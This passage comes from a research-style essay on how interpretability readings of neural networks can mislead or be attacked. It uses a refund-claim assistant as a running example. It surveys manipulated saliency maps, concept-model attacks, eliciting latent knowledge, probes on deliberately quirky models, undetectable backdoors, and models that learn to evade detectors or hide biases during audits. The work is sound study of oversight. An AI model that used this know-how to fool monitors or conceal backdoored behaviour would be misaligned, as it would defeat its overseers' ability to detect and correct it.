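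This makes reconstructed images more trustworthy. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed images without the usual penalty on unnatural-looking results, so none of the detail came from that penalty. They started from random noise or an unrelated photo and changed the pixels until the network's state matched the state produced by the target image. With the robust network, the result resembled the target image, even for kinds of objects the network had not seen in training. With the ordinary network, it often looked like the starting image. The robust reconstructions were only approximate, so a missing patch of rust would still not prove that the network had ignored it.

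Readable states reduce privacy. Rojas Gomez (2022) found in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* that the more robust a network is, the more easily a decoder can reconstruct images from its states, and noted that this may create security problems. If the refund company stored such states, anyone who obtained them might be able to recreate customers' photos.

Adversarial training can also make a network ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance-based examples, in which the correct answer changes but the network's output does not. Some of these examples were within the size limit used in training. A hairline crack in a toothbrush handle may change a photo less than the noise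 the network has learned to ignore. The company therefore has to test with altered photos that should change the reading as well as ones that should not.

### Correct readings that mislead people

Ghorbani and colleagues studied maps that show which pixels matter most for an image classifier's answer. In the simplest version, the importance of pixel value j is

|∂S/∂xⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the score for the chosen category. The top part measures how much the score would change if this value changed slightly, and the bottom part scales the results so that they add up to 1.

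The researchers looked for tiny changes that would alter the map without changing the answer. They tested three kinds of map on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. After the change to one photo, the network still recognised a truck, but the most important area on the map had moved to a cloud above it. Even random noise of the same strength left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in place, and the targeted changes were far more effective at altering the map.

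They had similar results with a method that explains an answer by listing the training images that influenced it most. A network had learned to tell roses from sunflowers. After a tiny change to a photo of a sunflower, the network was even more confident that it was a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses. On average, such changes left only two of the five most influential images in the top five.

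As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, each map correctly shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in that particular image. The network's sensitivity did differ between the two photos. The mistake is to treat the map as the reason for the network's answer, as a doctor might when deciding where to take a tissue sample. An attacker could exploit that mistake to draw the doctor's attention away from the relevant area.

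Checking whether the network's answers stay stable would not reveal the problem. For 1,000 small images, the researchers compared the direction of change that most affects the map with the direction that most affects the answer. The two were usually almost at right angles. The researchers suggest coarser inputs and less sharply curved networks might make maps more stable, but they did not test this.

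A simpler safeguard for an overseer who suspects that the cloud influenced the answer is to cover it and run the network again. Readings that use named concepts can also help. *Birds look like cars* (2025) points out that people can compare these concepts with the original image, which could make some manipulations much easier to discover than they would be with heat maps. An overseer can easily check "rust on the handle" against a photo, but would find it hard to know what a bright area on a heat map should look like.

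### Attacks on named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people read the same concept scores that the model uses to compute its answer, so an attacker cannot change those scores without affecting the computation. But the scores can still be false. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that remove, introduce or exchange concepts without changing the final answer. For example, a radiologist might see the correct arthritis grade with the wrong reasons, because many combinations of concepts lead to the same grade.

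Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a model easier or harder to fool. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite one earlier study that found models with concept bottlenecks more robust and another that found them less robust. They argue that the two studies measured different things, and they designed an experiment to distinguish those things.

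Researchers used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator also has an adjustable layer of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings. The researchers could change the random numbers slightly, which alters the picture gradually, or switch a concept, which alters a meaningful feature. They then compared an ordinary classifier with one that bases its predictions on concepts.

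On bird pictures, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary model for every kind and size of random change. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically significant. On ten easily distinguished categories of objects and animals, both models rarely changed their answers.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied results when they searched for the most damaging changes to the bird pictures. The concept model was harder to fool than the ordinary model when the attack went through the random numbers, but easier to fool when it went through the concepts. The bottleneck seems to filter out some irrelevant variation but also to give attackers another place to interfere. A test that uses only one of these attacks could support either side of the earlier disagreement, depending on which attack it uses.

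A longer list of concepts did not consistently help. In tests on the ten categories with the most switched concepts, the concept model with 27 concepts changed its answer in 9.29% of cases, compared with 9.42% for the ordinary model. With 36 concepts, the rates were 3.11% for the concept model and 2.65% for the ordinary model. These differences are small, and the experiment used generated pictures. It also added the concepts to networks that had already been trained, so models trained with a bottleneck from the start, such as those of Koh and colleagues, might behave differently.

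Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how far a model's concept scores have to move before its answer changes. For a model that distinguishes 15 bird species, special training, presented as a defence, reportedly raised this distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and reduced accuracy by only 2.2%. But the model has 312 concepts with scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. A model that gives different answers for different birds must change its answer somewhere between their scores, so the true distance cannot exceed about 17.7. The reported figure is therefore not good evidence that the defence works.

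### Guarantees within a fixed limit

A defence that has withstood every known attack may still fail against a new one. For some decoders, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size can alter the reading. They call this a certified bound.

The linear probe with 1,000 weights has a simple guarantee. If no number in the state changes by more than 0.01, the sum cannot change by more than 1.0. Any reading whose sum is more than 1.0 from the threshold is therefore safe from changes of this size, whoever chooses them. A reading with a sum of 0.5 has no such guarantee, and the company could send those cases to a person.

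This bound applies to changes in the state, but an attacker changes the input. Sridhar connects the two in a standard way. If a network's concept scores never change by more than L times the change in its input, an attacker must change the input by at least d/L to move the scores by a distance d. But L can be very large for a deep network, in which case the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input.

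Randomised smoothing avoids having to calculate L. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and uses the most common answer. If this answer is much more common than any other, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.13.

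Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per input, so each certified answer took 1,000 runs of the classifier. The number of copies also limits the guarantee. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, p_A is only guaranteed to be at least about 99.1%, at their confidence level and with 200 categories. R can then be at most about 2.4σ, however robust the classifier is. More noise allows a larger R but can make the answers less accurate.

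They also calculated a bound for named concepts, by switching each one at random with a fixed probability. A bound of 2 means the smoothed classifier will give the same answer whichever two concepts an attacker switches. The concept model did not consistently have larger bounds than the ordinary one in either test. On the bird pictures, the ordinary classifier generally had larger bounds for gradual changes. Smoothing made both models harder to fool in actual attacks, especially strong ones, so it may be useful as a defence as well as a measurement.

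These guarantees apply only to the generator's pictures and the kinds of change the researchers specified. They also guarantee only that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Switching the concept for wing colour makes the generator draw a bird with different wings, which might belong to another species. If it does, an unchanged answer is a mistake of the kind Jacobsen and colleagues describe. Before the refund company certifies a damage reading against small changes, it needs to make sure that none of those changes could turn an intact toothbrush into a cracked one.

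## Training data and training rewards that spoil the readings

Readings can also go wrong during training, before an attacker chooses an input for the finished system and decoder. The decoder's training examples may fit more than one way of answering, someone may tamper with the system's training, or the developer may reward the system for readings that look harmless.

### Two decoders that fit the same examples

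*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI protects a diamond. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the network must represent the tampering in its internal state. The paper's goal is therefore to train a decoder that uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

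People can only label situations they understand, and two kinds of decoder can fit their labels. A direct translator, as Christiano and colleagues call it, puts the network's state into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe.

The refund company would have the same problem if it trained a decoder to say whether a photo shows real damage, with labels from an expert on photographs:

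| Photo | What the assistant's state represents | What the expert believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rust | Real damage | Real damage | Yes | Yes |
| Clean toothbrush | No damage | No damage | No | No |
| Clumsy fake, with rust painted over the background | Fake | Fake | No | No |
| Convincing fake, which the assistant recognises from faint patterns in the pixels | Fake | Real damage | No | Yes |

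Suppose the company has 100 labelled photos of each of the first three kinds. Both decoders are correct on all 300, so their training error is the same, and a test on more photos of these kinds would not distinguish them either. They differ only on convincing fakes, which are the photos a fraudster will send.

Adding convincing fakes to the training data makes things worse if the expert labels them. Ten such photos would all get the wrong label, "yes". The human simulator would then match all 310 labels, and the direct translator would match only 300, or 97%. Christiano and colleagues point out that training favors the human simulator whenever labelers make mistakes.

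### Why better labels may not be enough

Adding examples where the labeller knows more than an observer would is only a partial remedy. A member of staff could make a convincing fake and label it correctly, which would count against a decoder that imitates the expert. But a decoder that imitates a more careful expert, who checks for every trick that people know, would pass this test and still miss a fake that the assistant recognises by a pattern unknown to people.

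AI assistants could help people discover such patterns. Christiano and colleagues reply that explaining everything a network has learned might take far more computing power than training it did. They also consider having people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, but that picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a familiar object such as a diamond.

These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a training method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They think it may be possible to make training favour the direct translator even when both decoders fit the labels equally well.

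ARC considered rewarding decoders whose answers vary more with the network's state, since a human simulator ignores most of it. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying reliability and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. No ideal evaluator is available during training, so this too relies on the model generalizing as intended.

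### What a recent theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of the argument into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the system's own beliefs. In symbols, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

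where o is what the system observes and the probabilities are the system's own. If the refund assistant considers a photo 70% likely to be fake, "fake" is the honest answer even if the photo turns out to be real.

The paper assumes a system that earns the highest possible training reward in every situation, including unfamiliar ones. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the system will always give the answers the evaluator would approve. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a system that gives the answers the evaluator would approve or one that answers honestly.

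The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that correct feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty, but training may still produce an honest system. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well, but real training methods do. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, which their theorem does not cover. But the table above shows that a decoder with full access to a state can still learn to predict the expert.

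### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can test which kind of decoder they have by building models whose answers can differ from what they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the name was Bob, the arithmetic models learned to label a sum as true if its first digit was one too high, as in 45 + 32 = 87.

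The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. They can differ for Bob, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when the model did not. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 and one that read Alice's knowledge scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three-quarters of the difference. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer instead. An overseer who chose a layer only by its probe's score on Alice's questions could therefore end up with a probe that predicts the model's wrong answers.

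The models' states still contained the correct answers. When the researchers trained probes directly on Bob's questions with correct labels, the probes did almost as well as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). So the quarter was missing mostly because the probes failed to carry over to Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs almost no labels and finds a direction in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. It recovered 54% of the difference when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. Varying the wording of the questions also lowered the results. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average across methods fell from 63% to 41%.

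An alternative is to look for unusual internal states without asking what they mean. Mallen and colleagues described the normal range of probe readings with their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the readings vary and how they vary together. They then scored each new set of readings x by

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which is large when x is far outside the normal range. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95, though the detector had seen only Alice's easy questions.

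*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names they had not seen in training. On Mistral 7B, this made detection harder for most subjects, often much harder, apparently because the original detectors had been responding to a new name as well as a wrong answer.

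The detectors' average AUC also varied by subject. For both models tested, it was around 0.9 on arithmetic but close to 0.5, or chance, on whether a review was positive. Detectors generally did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model, although in several cases that model had barely learned to behave differently for the two roles. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

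Probes for truthfulness also depend on their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B, where they scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had learned from. But a probe trained on one special kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from earlier work failed to detect lies that tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so broader training data can help a great deal if someone can label it.

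A probe that works on many kinds of statement may still not read belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that anyone who labels a description of a state as true has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it away. Experiments with Alice and Bob avoid this problem because the researchers know the correct answers and installed the mistakes themselves. They can't get labels this way for what a company's model has come to suspect about a customer.

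### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is an input feature that switches on behaviour an attacker has chosen. An attacker can plant one by adding examples to the training data or, with more access, by interfering with the training itself. If the refund company tests its assistant on ordinary claims, the tests will almost certainly not include the trigger by chance.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a careful customer could find such a trigger. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. For a classifier h̃ with outputs 1 and −1, the key turns an input x into a nearby input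 x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from a classifier h that an honest company would have trained.

One of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from a customer who can run the program but can't look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, such a customer can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored program and the original give different outputs.

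The other result matters more for readable checkpoints because it applies even when the customer can inspect every weight and all the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network that use randomly drawn features. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe are infeasible. If they are right, no efficient inspection method, including any decoder the customer trains, can detect the backdoor.

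This leaves the question open for most networks in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a single layer of weights from a known random distribution, whereas a trained network's weights follow no known formula and its layers affect one another. Kalavasis and colleagues have a construction for arbitrary networks, but it depends on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the question for deeper networks.

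The theorem also concerns a customer who has the network but no triggered input. It doesn't rule out internal states that look abnormal while the network is processing such an input. A reading during use might therefore reveal something that inspection before use cannot, as in Ramjee's experiment with probes on a model with a hidden trigger.

The prospects are better if the attacker can only tamper with data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that reach the model only through the labels of its training examples. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples with and without the trigger, Train the training method, and B a check of whether the resulting model misbehaves on an input x. Then

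h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a trigger detector. An auditor who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can train a model in the same way and use it to recognise the trigger. So if a trigger is too hard for the auditor to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model through labels either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the auditor's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be hard to learn. The main weakness for oversight is that the auditor needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a company that has never seen a triggered claim does not have. Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make such examples hard to find.

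### Rewarding a reading for looking harmless

If the refund company deducts points when a reading indicates a doubtful claim, training can change the assistant's states instead of its decisions. The change can be small for a linear probe, because its reading depends on only one direction in the state. In a state of 1,000 numbers, training can shift the states along that direction until the probe no longer detects doubt, while the other 999 directions still carry the information that the claim is doubtful. A more complex decoder responds to more of the state, but training will favour any change that removes the penalised readings without much reducing the rest of the reward.

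Researchers who have trained models against detectors report that some models learn to evade the detector while continuing the unwanted behaviour. They also report that strong regularisation, a penalty for moving far from the original model, makes this less likely. The penalty limits how much the model can learn, so a developer may have to give up some improvement on the task.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another author's interpretation of a leading interpretability researcher's views, describes a benefit and a risk of giving a model feedback on how it reaches its answers. Teachers give this kind of feedback when they ask students to show their work. It could steer training away from models that people can't understand, but it could also produce a model that only looks transparent.

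Olah mainly hopes that developers will instead use the same tools to audit a finished model, discard it if the audit finds a problem, and train another. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a dangerous model, and the audit catches 90% of these and never rejects a safe one. Then 80% of runs produce a safe model that passes and 2% produce a dangerous one that passes, so about 2.4% (2/82) of the models that pass are dangerous. Each run starts afresh, so training doesn't adapt any model to the audit.

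According to the post, auditing can help a lot as long as the system "isn't actively trying to deceive your interpretability tools". If it is, the 90% catch rate measured on other models no longer applies. The rate also doesn't apply if every training run uses data with the same hidden trigger and the audit can't detect it, because retraining would only produce another model that passes the audit.

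Olah's team tested its tools with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. This is a harder test than looking for accidental faults, but the network hasn't been trained to defeat the tools. Anthropic's audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, in which agents sometimes succeeded without the training data, had a similar limit. The model had learned to conceal its biases in conversation, which is different from learning to produce states that a decoder will misdescribe.

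### Safeguards and how far they go

The most direct safeguard is to keep a decoder's output out of the reward. The refund company could train its assistant on whether payments were correct and use the decoder only to check the result. It would also have to keep the decoder's output from guiding its staff's training decisions. If engineers change the training data or settings every time the decoder raises an alarm, and stop once the alarms stop, they are selecting by hand for readings that raise no alarm. A second decoder that nobody consults until the end would give a better check, but only the first time it is used.

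This rule can allow Dingeto's decodability training, which rewards accurate readings rather than harmless-looking ones. But that training requires correct labels, and the company lacks them for claims its own experts get wrong.

Mallen and colleagues argue that a method for reading knowledge can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgement, as long as it goes wrong in different cases. Such independence is hard to get by using several decoders. Johnston and colleagues compared anomaly detectors across many subjects and layers, and the scores of two detectors that used internal states in different ways correlated at 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that measured how changes to the states affect the answer, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

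Methods that don't read internal states may help an auditor more than methods that do. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the methods that helped the auditor most used only the models' text. The same group's earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that both text-based methods and methods that read internal states could recover a secret word.

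A company can also record where its training data came from, so that it can trace a suspicious example and remove others from the same source. This helps against outsiders who add false examples, but it wouldn't have helped the bank in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues, since the dishonest company used exactly the data it had promised. The bank would also need to supply the random numbers itself, or get proof that the company drew them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider such proofs possible in principle, but they take much more computation than the training alone. They also only work if the bank can specify the training method, which a bank that hires the company for its expertise usually can't do.

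The customer could instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Randomised smoothing can work, but only if the customer knows roughly how much a triggered input differs from an ordinary one. An attacker who knows how much noise the smoothing adds can plan for it.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, so a model earns no direct reward for written reasoning that looks harmless. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes how a model writes one may change how it writes the other. Hiding the chain of thought from graders also can't make a model write its reasoning down, and unwritten reasoning is the main difficulty with GPT-6 Astra.
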